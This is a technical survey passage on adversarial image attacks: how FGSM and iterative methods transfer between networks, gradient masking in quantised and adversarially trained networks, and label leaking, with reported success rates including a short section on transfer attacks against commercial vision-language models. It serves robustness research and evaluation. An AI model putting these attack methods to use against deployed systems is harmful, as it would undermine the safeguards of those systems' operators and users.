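An experiment with an ensemble gave more direct evidence that one network's gradient works on others. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random seed. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when FGSM used the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used the gradient of just one member. The networks shared an architecture and a training set, though, so this was the easiest case, in which the hypothesis would predict high transfer.

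Attacks transfer less well between different types of network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and ε = 16/255. FGSM caused error rates of 33–55% in three other convolutional networks, but only 12–19% in four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

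Low FGSM transfer from convolutional networks to transformers probably reflects both a mismatch of gradients and the transformers' own resistance, since some targets are easier to fool than others. An attack designed for transformers and computed on one called ViT gave an error rate of 80.3% on VGG-16, a convolutional network, and 61.3% on PiT, another transformer. If transfer depended only on similarity of architecture, the error rate would be higher on PiT.

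### Why the weaker attack transferred better

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks might overfit to the source network's parameters. The two-pixel example shows how this could happen. The source's loss rises by 2a + b − 20ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. Suppose the target's loss lacks the interaction term and rises by 2a + b. The single-step and iterative attacks both use only the source, with ε = 0.1.

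| Attack | Final changes (a, b) | Gain on the source | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Iterative | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The iterative attack lowers the second pixel to exploit an interaction that exists only in the source. FGSM ignores the interaction, and in this example its direction is the best one for the target. But real networks share some of their curvature, so following the source's loss more closely can sometimes help against the target.

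Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Taking ten steps instead of FGSM's one raised the error rate on ResNet-50 from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered it on all twelve other networks tested. On VGG-16, the error rate fell from 54.6% to 36.5%.

The least-likely-class attack may also transfer poorly because its changes are meant to imitate the class that the source ranks last, and the target may respond to them differently. Wang and colleagues tested attacks towards a chosen class by computing a basic 300-step attack on four convolutional networks at once. Three of these networks assigned the chosen class to about 99% of the images or more, but each of the four transformers did so for fewer than 1%. This difference in response can explain only part of the low transfer rate that Kurakin and colleagues found, because they counted any wrong answer as a success, which is a much easier standard.

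### How iterative attacks overtook FGSM

Attacks developed since 2016 show that there is no general trade-off between how well an attack fools its source network and how well it transfers, although Kurakin and colleagues thought at the time that there might be one. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes iterative FGSM as the common basis of transfer attacks. Most improvements to it are meant to keep the extra steps from following details specific to the source network.

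Momentum is the simplest change. MI-FGSM keeps a running total m of the gradients from earlier steps and takes the signs of that total:

m ← μm + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(m))

μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades, and α is the step size. Dividing by the L1 norm stops one step with a very large gradient from dominating the total. A pixel's contributions accumulate if its derivative keeps the same sign across steps and partly cancel if the sign keeps changing.

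Some attacks transform the image before computing each gradient, for instance by randomly resizing it and padding the edges. A perturbation that still works on the resized images depends less on how the source network responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. Other attacks combine the outputs or losses of several source networks, which favours directions that harm all of them.

The next table shows the results of these changes when the attack uses ResNet-50's gradient. The "attack success rate" that Wang and colleagues report is the network's error rate on the altered images, since their formula counts every one that the network misclassifies. The two middle columns average their results for each type of target. The last column gives their own average over thirteen networks and defences, including ResNet-50 itself.

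| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 30.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 27.7% |
| Iterative with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Momentum with resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

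MEF searches for a perturbation that has a high loss and is surrounded by others that do too, so a small difference between networks is less likely to stop it from working. OPS computes gradients over many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. Both methods fool the source network on nearly every image and still transfer far better than FGSM. FGSM's 30.3% is ahead of plain iterative FGSM, as it was in 2016, but behind almost every later method.

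Using several source networks also improves transfer. With momentum and four convolutional sources instead of one, the average error rate on the transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) links transfer to visual features that different networks share, citing attacks that amplify changes in a network's hidden layers. The benchmark results for such attacks are mixed. One averaged 37.7%, no better than MI-FGSM, but another, which is designed to separate shared features from those specific to the source, averaged 71.6%.

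Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. The ranking of MEF and OPS therefore matters less than the gap between both and FGSM. FGSM also requires less computation. It needs one gradient, while MI-FGSM needed ten in this benchmark and many of the newest methods compute several at every step.

FGSM remains a common baseline. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging networks, includes it as the single-step method among seven attacks, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. But a new transfer attack has to beat much stronger methods than FGSM to be worth using. Wang and colleagues found that several recent gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that adjusts each gradient using others from nearby points. AdaMSI-FGM, one of the later methods, averaged 39.9%, compared with 52.7%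 for VMI-FGSM.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and text together, for example to answer a question about a photograph. FGSM is weak against them in the few results available. Wizwand's *OCR VQA on TextVQA (test)*, a web listing of benchmark results from February 2026, covers questions about text in images. FGSM lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.7% and PrismVLM's from 61.9% to 49.7%. PGD lowered them to 37.5% and 31.4%.

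These figures are poor evidence about transfer because they may come from direct attacks. Momentum left accuracies of 37.2% and 31.6%, almost the same as PGD, and MEF did little better. In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, momentum and MEF made almost no difference on the source network but a large difference on other networks.

Researchers studying transfer to commercial models use stronger, iterative attacks, and success rates vary widely between targets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that a refined attack with momentum raised the success rate from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5.

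The success rate also depends on the source network. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested an existing attack with two versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as the source. The attack succeeded 38.4% of the time with the larger version and 21.0% with the smaller one.

Success rates for these models are also hard to compare with classification error rates, because a description of an image can be partly wrong. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) scores how well a caption matches the image and counts an attack as successful when the score falls below a threshold. Its attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. A lower threshold would give lower success rates for the same captions.

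## Testing networks with quantised weights and activations

Quantising a network means storing its weights, or computing its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), at lower precision than the usual 32-bit floating point. Storing the weights in 8 bits each cuts the memory they need to a quarter, and storing them in one bit each cuts it to a thirty-second. This lets networks run on phones and on microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and appliances. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the example of a chip with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory.

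FGSM often has a low success rate on heavily quantised networks, which can be mistaken for robustness. In most of the cases researchers have examined closely, low precision had only made the gradient unreliable, and a different attack or a small change to FGSM fooled the network.

### Low-precision weights and low-precision activations

A common rounding rule for a value x between 0 and 1 is

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

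where n is the number of bits. It leaves 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels. A value of 0.62 stays at about 0.62 with 8 bits but becomes 0.60 with 4 bits, 0.67 with 2 and 1 with a single bit. Binary networks usually use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Engineers can round a finished network, which is called post-training quantisation, or train it with the rounding in place so that it adapts. Below 8 bits they usually train with the rounding.

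If only the weights are rounded, an attacker can still compute the exact input gradient by backpropagation, because the weights are constants once training is over. Rounded activations, however, lie on the path from the pixels to the logits. Like rounding the input, rounding activations has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a single layer of rounded activations can make the whole input gradient zero.

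The straight-through estimator works here as it does for rounded images. Lin and colleagues write a rounded activation as a + (Q(a) − a) and treat the part in brackets as a constant when differentiating, so the derivative is 1. A binary activation is +1 when its input is positive and −1 when it is negative. The usual estimator gives it a derivative of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. Training with rounded activations needs the same substitute derivative, so the code often contains it already.

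The estimator can be right on average but wrong for almost every unit. Suppose an attack lowers the input of a binary unit by 0.1. The estimator predicts that the output also falls by 0.1, but the output stays the same if the input was 0.9 and falls by 2 if it was 0.05. When inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, 5% of the units flip, and the average change is the predicted 0.1. But the effect on later layers depends on which units flip, and the estimator gives no information about that. With 4 bits, the levels are closer together and the individual errors are smaller.

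### Saturated logits in 32-bit arithmetic

An attack that uses exact gradients can still fail if the logits are too large. Ordinary starting weights are made smaller as a unit's number of inputs grows, but binary weights cannot be. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1 with random signs, the result is typically about 32 with weights of size 1, compared with about 1 with weights of size 0.03. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found logits about four times as large in a binary network as in a full-precision one.

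Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy this is pⱼ for each wrong class j and p_y − 1 for the true class y, where p stands for the network's confidence. With two classes, y and k, the input gradient is therefore

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)w_y + pₖwₖ

where w_y and wₖ are the gradients of the two logits with respect to the pixels. If the true logit is larger by a margin m, pₖ is about e⁻ᵐ. In exact arithmetic p_y − 1 equals −pₖ, and the gradient points along wₖ − w_y at any margin.

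A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding less than 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax divides by a sum of the form 1 + e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. Above a margin of 24 × ln 2, or about 17, the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the true-class term becomes zero. The wrong-class term stays nonzero at larger margins because the format can represent very small numbers when they aren't added to 1. The smallest ordinary one is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which e⁻ᵐ reaches at a margin of about 87. Some hardware also keeps "subnormal" numbers, which have fewer significant digits and extend the limit to about 103.

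| Logit margin | True-class term | Wrong-class term | Effect on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 | Works normally |
| 10 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 | Works normally |
| 20 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Ignores the true class |
| 90 | 0 | 0, or 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ with subnormals | Image unchanged, or ignores the true class |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | Image unchanged |

At a margin of 110, every entry of the gradient is zero. Since sign(0) = 0, FGSM returns the original image at any ε, and the tester records a success rate of 0%.

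Between about 17 and 87, the attack still changes the image, but sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a pixel raises the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1 per unit of brightness. The correct derivative is pₖ × (1 − 3), which is negative, so FGSM should darken the pixel. Without the true-class term, the computed derivative is pₖ × 1, so FGSM brightens the pixel and increases the true logit's lead over the wrong one.

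Multiplying the logits by four raises a margin of 5, which is 99.3% confidence with two classes, to 20, and a margin of 25 to 100. The exact thresholds also depend on the code. Averaging the loss over 128 images divides each gradient by 128, which lowers the upper threshold from 87 to about 82. Computing the softmax in 16-bit floating point lowers the two thresholds to about 8 and 17, while 64-bit arithmetic raises them to about 37 and 708.

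Galloway and colleagues tested binary networks on MNIST with and without a small learned number, for example 0.01, that multiplied the hidden-layer activations to counter large logits. They also trained a small substitute network to imitate each network's answers, then attacked the original network with FGSM images made on the substitute. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 for the largest networks tested.

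| Network | FGSM with its own gradient | FGSM transferred from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned scaling | 16% | 54% |

When FGSM uses each network's own gradient, the plain binary network looks far more robust than the full-precision one. The transfer attack reverses this ranking, so the binary network does not resist perturbations in general. The learned scaling also removes the binary network's entire advantage. Galloway and colleagues concluded that binarising a network did not substantially improve its robustness to single-step attacks.

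However, they trained the scaled network separately, so it differs from the plain one in more than logit size. A better-controlled test would use the same network and change only the attack.

### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax when they compute the attack. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network gives the same answer to every image. The gradient becomes

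∇ₓJ = β × [(p_y(β) − 1)w_y + Σ pⱼ(β)wⱼ]

where the sum covers the wrong classes and p(β) is the confidence computed from the rescaled logits. With two classes, a margin of 100 and β = 0.1, the rescaled margin is 10. The true-class and wrong-class terms come back as −0.000045 and 0.000045, and multiplying both by 0.1 doesn't affect any sign. FGSM then takes the step it would have taken in exact arithmetic.

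With more than two classes, β also changes the direction of the attack. A very small β makes the confidences almost equal, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once instead of the most promising one. This may be why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened FGSM on an adversarially trained full-precision network, raising robust accuracy from 62.4% to 69.5%.

Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose β. One starts from how strongly the network amplifies small changes, averaged over 100 test images, and picks the β that brings this amplification to about 1. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the confidence in the true class below 1 − ρ, which holds if

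β < −ln(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

where d is the number of classes and γ is the difference between the largest and smallest logit. They set ρ = 0.01. For ten classes the numerator is then 6.8, so logits that span 100 need a β below 0.068. The other method tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image. An FGSM image took 0.015 seconds without rescaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with the second.

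They attacked CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 levels, with a random start before both FGSM and PGD. The table gives robust accuracy, with β chosen image by image for the rescaled attacks.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled | PGD | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2% | 40.5% | 2.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
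| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.7% | 40.8% | 19.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5% | 57.6% | 3.4% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7% | 79.9% | 15.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% |

Multiplying the logits of the fully binary VGG-16 by a constant reduced its accuracy under PGD from 78% to almost zero, although the network had appeared exceptionally robust under both standard attacks. Running ordinary PGD from twenty random starts instead of one was much less effective, lowering accuracy on the VGG-16 with binary weights only from 47.3% to 38.5%.

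PGD achieved the near-perfect success rate. Rescaled FGSM left the four fully binary networks tested with accuracies of 15% to 27%. An attack that uses one gradient from a straight-through estimator evidently misses adversarial inputs that an attack using twenty finds.

Gupta and Ajanthan also measured how many gradient signs were zero. If no entry is zero, the signs of a CIFAR-10 gradient have a Euclidean length of √3,072, or about 55.4. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights the average length was 43.9, so between 21% and 37% of all entries were zero, depending on how the zeros were spread over the images. Rescaling restored the full length. The fully binary ResNet-18 had practically no zeros even before rescaling, yet rescaling halved its accuracy under FGSM. A tester who only looks for zero gradients would therefore miss the problem. Either the loss of the true-class term at moderate margins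 or the changed weighting of the wrong classes could explain such a case.

Another remedy is to leave out the softmax. Gupta and Ajanthan tried a loss built from differences between logits, which lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights from 40.5% to 19.7% under FGSM and from 27.0% to zero under PGD. It did not help FGSM on the fully binary version, where accuracy was still 41.8%.

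Rescaling matters much less for networks that are not overconfident. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with binary weights, it lowered accuracy under FGSM only from 55.1% to 53.8%. Under PGD, this network's accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 48.7% for its full-precision counterpart, so the binary network was less robust here.

### Comparing weights with activations

Bernhard and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They quantised only the weights in some networks and both the weights and activations in others, using 1 to 4 bits. Besides FGSM, they used two attacks that need no backward pass. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed images. ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount and compares the outputs, aiming to keep the total change to the image small in Euclidean distance. The table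 gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, with FGSM and SPSA limited to a maximum change of about 0.03.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights | 88% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights | 88% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 16% | 56% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 19% | 0% | 83% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 18% | 0% | 73% |

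Low-precision weights gave no protection at any bit width. Only the fully binary network resisted FGSM, and its accuracy was still 66% under an iterative version of the attack. SPSA reduced that to 16%, so most of the apparent robustness came from a misleading gradient. The remaining 16% could be real robustness, or the jagged loss could have been hard for SPSA to search. The fully binary network also lost ten percentage points of clean accuracy.

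ZOO failed on every network with low-precision activations, including those that SPSA broke completely. Changing one pixel slightly usually leaves every activation at its old level, so ZOO measures a derivative of zero. When an activation changes level, the output jumps and ZOO measures a very large derivative. Rounding can also interfere with attacks that avoid backpropagation, so the failure of such an attack doesn't confirm that a network is robust.

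### When rounding cancels the attack and when it strengthens it

Rounding inside the network also changes the perturbation. With 2-bit activations between 0 and 1, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose an activation is 0.40 for the clean image and 0.48 for the attacked one. Both round to 1/3, so this part of the perturbation disappears. If the attack raises the activation to 0.52, it rounds to 2/3, and the difference grows from 0.12 to 0.33. Bernhard and colleagues call the cancellation a quantisation value shift and describe the same effect for rounded weights.

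Lin and colleagues compared activations for clean and attacked images after the first layer of a Wide ResNet, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative difference between the clean and attacked activations when ε was below about 3 pixel levels and increased it above that.

The increase follows from the spacing between levels, Δ. If activations are evenly spread, rounding them leaves the average shift δ unchanged, as coarse rounding of the input does. But it replaces many small shifts with a few large jumps, so the root-mean-square shift grows from δ to √(δΔ). Lin and colleagues limited activations to between 0 and 6, so 3 bits give a spacing of 0.86, and a uniform shift of 0.1 becomes a root-mean-square shift of 0.29. The decrease for small perturbations requires activations that stay away from the rounding boundaries. Many ReLU outputs do, because they are exactly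 zero for every negative input, and a small rise from zero rounds back to zero.

A small perturbation can grow as it passes through the network. If each layer enlarged the relative difference by 30%, the difference would be almost 14 times as large after ten layers. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification and found that it is stronger with fewer bits. The accuracies below are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at ε = 8 levels. The success rates assume that the attack corrects none of the network's errors on clean images.

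| Precision of activations | Clean | FGSM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 59% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 68% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 80% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 85% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 90% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 79% |

At 5 bits, the network loses almost no clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack falls by nine points, so testing only clean accuracy after quantisation would miss this drop.

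The remedy, Defensive Quantization, keeps each layer from enlarging perturbations by adding a training penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the matrix preserves Euclidean distances. If perturbations stay small in every layer, rounding is more likely to remove them than to enlarge them. With the strongest penalty in the comparison, accuracy under FGSM was 49.1% at full precision and between 49.8% and 51.8% at 1 to 5 bits. Most of the improvement over 39.3% therefore came from the penalty, and rounding added at most 2.7 points.

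On its own, this method gives little protection against PGD. In a further test with 1-bit activations and a stronger penalty, accuracy was 53% under FGSM but 4% under PGD, compared with 39% and 1% for an ordinary network. The method helped more when added to adversarial training, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

### Transfer from full-precision networks

An attacker often has the public full-precision version of a network while the device runs a quantised one. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested this case with microcontroller networks that they trained at full precision and then rounded to 16 or 8 bits. Their format varies the number of fractional bits between parts of each layer. They argue that this prevents anyone from computing an exact gradient on the quantised network, so they ran their gradient attacks, which did not include FGSM, only on the 32-bit original.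 The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| Attack on the 32-bit network | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (shortest Euclidean change) | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, maximum norm | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network seems to resist the two attacks that minimise the Euclidean size of the change. These attacks stop just across the class boundary and are also the most sensitive to rounding of the input. Their average change per input value was only about a quarter of a pixel level, assuming inputs between 0 and 1, so converting the images to 8 bits would erase most of it. AutoAttack made an average change about three times as large and transferred almost completely. FGSM with a budget of several levels should behave more like AutoAttack, because it uses the full budget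 at every pixel.

Bernhard and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Of the FGSM images that fooled their full-precision CIFAR-10 network, 31% also fooled all four fully quantised ones. They attribute this to cancellation and to gradients that point in nearly unrelated directions at different bit widths. But they trained each network separately with its own rounding, so their test combines the effect of low precision with the ordinary difficulty of transferring attacks between separately trained networks. Costa and Pinto rounded one trained network, which isolates the effect of precision.

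Costa and Pinto also report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks, meaning that the gradients are at right angles. This is hard to reconcile with the almost complete transfer of AutoAttack, since a perturbation at right angles to the target's gradient should do little harm in the linear approximation. They had to convert the quantised network back to 32 bits to compute its gradient, which may have distorted the result.

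Conspicuous perturbations lose less of their effect at low precision than subtle ones do. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) transferred small visible patches, which replace part of the image and are not limited by ε. On CIFAR-10, the patches' success rate against a ResNet-20 fell only from 87% at 32 bits to 84% at 8 bits and 74% at 2 bits. On ImageNet it fell further, from 89% to 60% for an Inception v3 trained with 8-bit rounding. It also fell from 92% to 62% for a vision transformer rounded after training, so separate training cannot be the only reason for weak transfer.

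### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Ajanthan found strong gradient masking in networks with binary weights, whereas Bernhard and colleagues found none. This is probably mainly because of the last layer. Gupta and Ajanthan's CIFAR-10 networks had binary weights in every layer, including the one that produces the logits. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, and when they quantised only the weights, the logits varied about as much as in the original network. Gupta and Ajanthan's ImageNet results support this explanation. Those binary networks had full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors, and ordinary FGSM and PGD broke them without rescaling.

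Lin and colleagues' finding that quantisation makes networks more vulnerable rests largely on FGSM, under which accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at 5 bits. This may mean only that FGSM found more of the adversarial inputs that already existed, since PGD at the same ε cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 1%. Adversarial images transferred from a separate VGG-16 also did more damage to the quantised networks, which is better evidence that quantisation reduced robustness. Bernhard and colleagues saw no loss of robustness at 2 to 4 bits on CIFAR-10, but FGSM had already reduced their full-precision network's accuracy to 12%.

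The kind of activation also matters. Lin and colleagues repeated an earlier defence that passes activations through the tanh function before rounding them to 2 bits. Under PGD, which used the network's own gradient, an adversarially trained network with this defence had 71.0% accuracy, compared with 50.5% at full precision. On images transferred from another network, the quantised network was less accurate than the full-precision one, at 61.6% compared with 65.6%. With ReLU-based rounding, accuracy under PGD was only 48.9%, so the advantage disappeared.

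Costa and Pinto make the strongest case for a real gain in robustness at 8 bits. They ran Square Attack, which adds random square patterns and keeps those that increase the error, directly on each CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under attack was 6.1% at 32 bits, 16.4% at 16 bits and 82.3% at 8 bits. They also used an attack that starts with a misclassified image and moves it gradually closer to the original. The average final Euclidean distance between the two was 0.19 on the 32-bit network and 1.38 on the 8-bit one. They conclude that lower precision moves the class boundaries further from the images.

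Their transfer results contradict this for CIFAR-10. Square Attack images made on the 32-bit network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%, compared with 82.3% when it was attacked directly. The AutoAttack images were on average only 0.17 away from the originals, and the 8-bit network classified 9.8% of them correctly. Converting them to 8 bits could add at most about 0.11 to that distance. So most images lie much closer than 1.38 to a class boundary, which the direct attacks failed to find. Costa and Pinto acknowledge gradient masking in Square Attack's results. Measured by AutoAttack, the 8-bit network's advantage over the 32-bit one is 2.7 percentage points, and an attack adapted to the 8-bit network could reduce it further.

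## Testing networks trained on single-step adversarial examples

Training a network on single-step adversarial examples can make its gradients unreliable for crafting single-step attacks, because unreliable gradients lower the training loss. Low precision also makes gradients unreliable, but only as a side effect. After such training, FGSM may almost never fool the network, while an iterative attack fools it nearly every time.

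### The training loop

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 images. For each batch, they took 16 of the images, ran a one-step attack on them using the network's current weights, and put the attacked versions in place of the clean ones. They then updated the weights once on the mixed batch, using the loss

(sum of clean losses + 0.3 × sum of attacked losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

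The adversarial examples made up half of each batch but carried only about 23% of the weight in the training loss. Each image got a new ε between 0 and 16 pixel levels, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

In the main experiment, training used adversarial examples made with the one-step attack towards the least likely class. At ε = 16, this training raised accuracy under the attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the network's clean accuracy of 77.6%. Under the iterative version of the attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

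Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how the two results can occur together. Ideally, adversarial training would look for weights θ that give a low loss even on the worst image in the box:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + η, y), with every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε

Single-step training replaces the maximum loss over the box with the loss at the one image the attack produces. This loss can be low because the box contains no harmful images, or because it contains harmful images that the attack misses. The weights determine both the classification and the gradient that the attack uses, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues call this solution a degenerate minimum.

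### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues first noticed the problem when they trained and tested a network with FGSM and the attack appeared to improve its accuracy. The table compares these results with those from training and testing on the least-likely-class attack.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
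| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Each clean image lies inside its own box, so a network's accuracy on the worst image in each box cannot exceed its accuracy on the clean images. At ε = 8, the network must have misclassified at least 12.1% of the test images when they were clean but classified them correctly after FGSM changed them. These images make up more than half of its clean errors.

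The cause is the true label in the FGSM formula. The pattern of signs depends on this label and so contains information about it, and a single gradient step produces patterns regular enough for a network to recognise. Suppose the network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog. The tester runs FGSM with the label "cat", which should push the image even further from the right answer. But the network has trained on many cat photographs with the pattern that this label produces, so the pattern can lead the network to answer "cat".

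Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not. Leaking can occur without raising accuracy on adversarial images above accuracy on clean ones. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM inputs leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3, but this had gone unnoticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

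For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack with the predicted label instead of the true one. Accuracy on attacked images then no longer exceeds clean accuracy, but the attack's success rate stays the same even if the network is inferring the label from the perturbation pattern, because the two labels differ only on images the network already gets wrong. The least-likely-class attack is a better check because it changes the pattern on every image. The accuracy gain also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are less predictable.

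Training with the predicted label did not work well. After 90,000 training steps, it gave an accuracy of 40.0% under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training. Training with the least likely class or a random class gave about 72%, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend these two. Neither removes the problem when the test uses the true label. At ε = 8, the network trained with random classes scored slightly higher under FGSM (76.5%) than on clean images (76.4%).

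### Misleading gradients near the data

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on examples from the least-likely-class attack, and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained the same way. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256. All three direct attacks push the input towards the least likely class rather than away from the true label. The random start uses half of the perturbation budget for a step with random signs, as in R+FGSM. The last column gives the error rate under the most successful of 20 transfer attacks.

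| Network | Clean | One step | Random start and one step | Two steps | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 40.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |

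The one-step attack raises the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by less than five percentage points, to 26.6%. Using half of the perturbation budget for a step with random signs raises the error rate to 64.8%, even though it halves the predicted increase in loss. Adversarial images transferred from other networks also do more damage than images made with the network's own gradient, although an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

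A random start also made the attack on ordinary networks more successful, by 6 to 10 points, so only a much larger gain, such as 38 points, is strong evidence of gradient masking.

An example with a single pixel shows how sharp curvature near the data can send the step in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening the pixel lowers the loss by 0.3 per level within 2 levels of its clean value, but raises the loss by 0.1 per level over the rest of the range. The attack can change the pixel by at most 16 levels.

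| Attack | Movement of the pixel, in levels | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → −16 | −0.8 |
| Two steps of 8 | 0 → −8 → 0 | 0 |
| Random start of 8, then a step of 8 | 0 → +8 → +16, or 0 → −8 → 0 | +0.8 or 0, average +0.4 |
| Best possible change | 0 → +16 | +0.8 |

FGSM relies on the slope at the clean value, so it darkens the pixel, which lowers the loss. Starting from a random point moves the pixel out of the misleading region before the attack computes the gradient. The random-start attack also beats the two-step attack, which wastes its first step. The ranking was the same on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where the error rate was 64.8% under the random-start attack and 58.3% under the two-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the model's local gradients were worse than random directions.

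The gradient in this example is large but mispredicts the change in loss. On the real network, the average size of the gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, so checking for zero gradients would not reveal the masking. Comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change, ε‖g‖₁, does reveal it. In the example, the predicted change is +4.8 and the actual change is −0.8.

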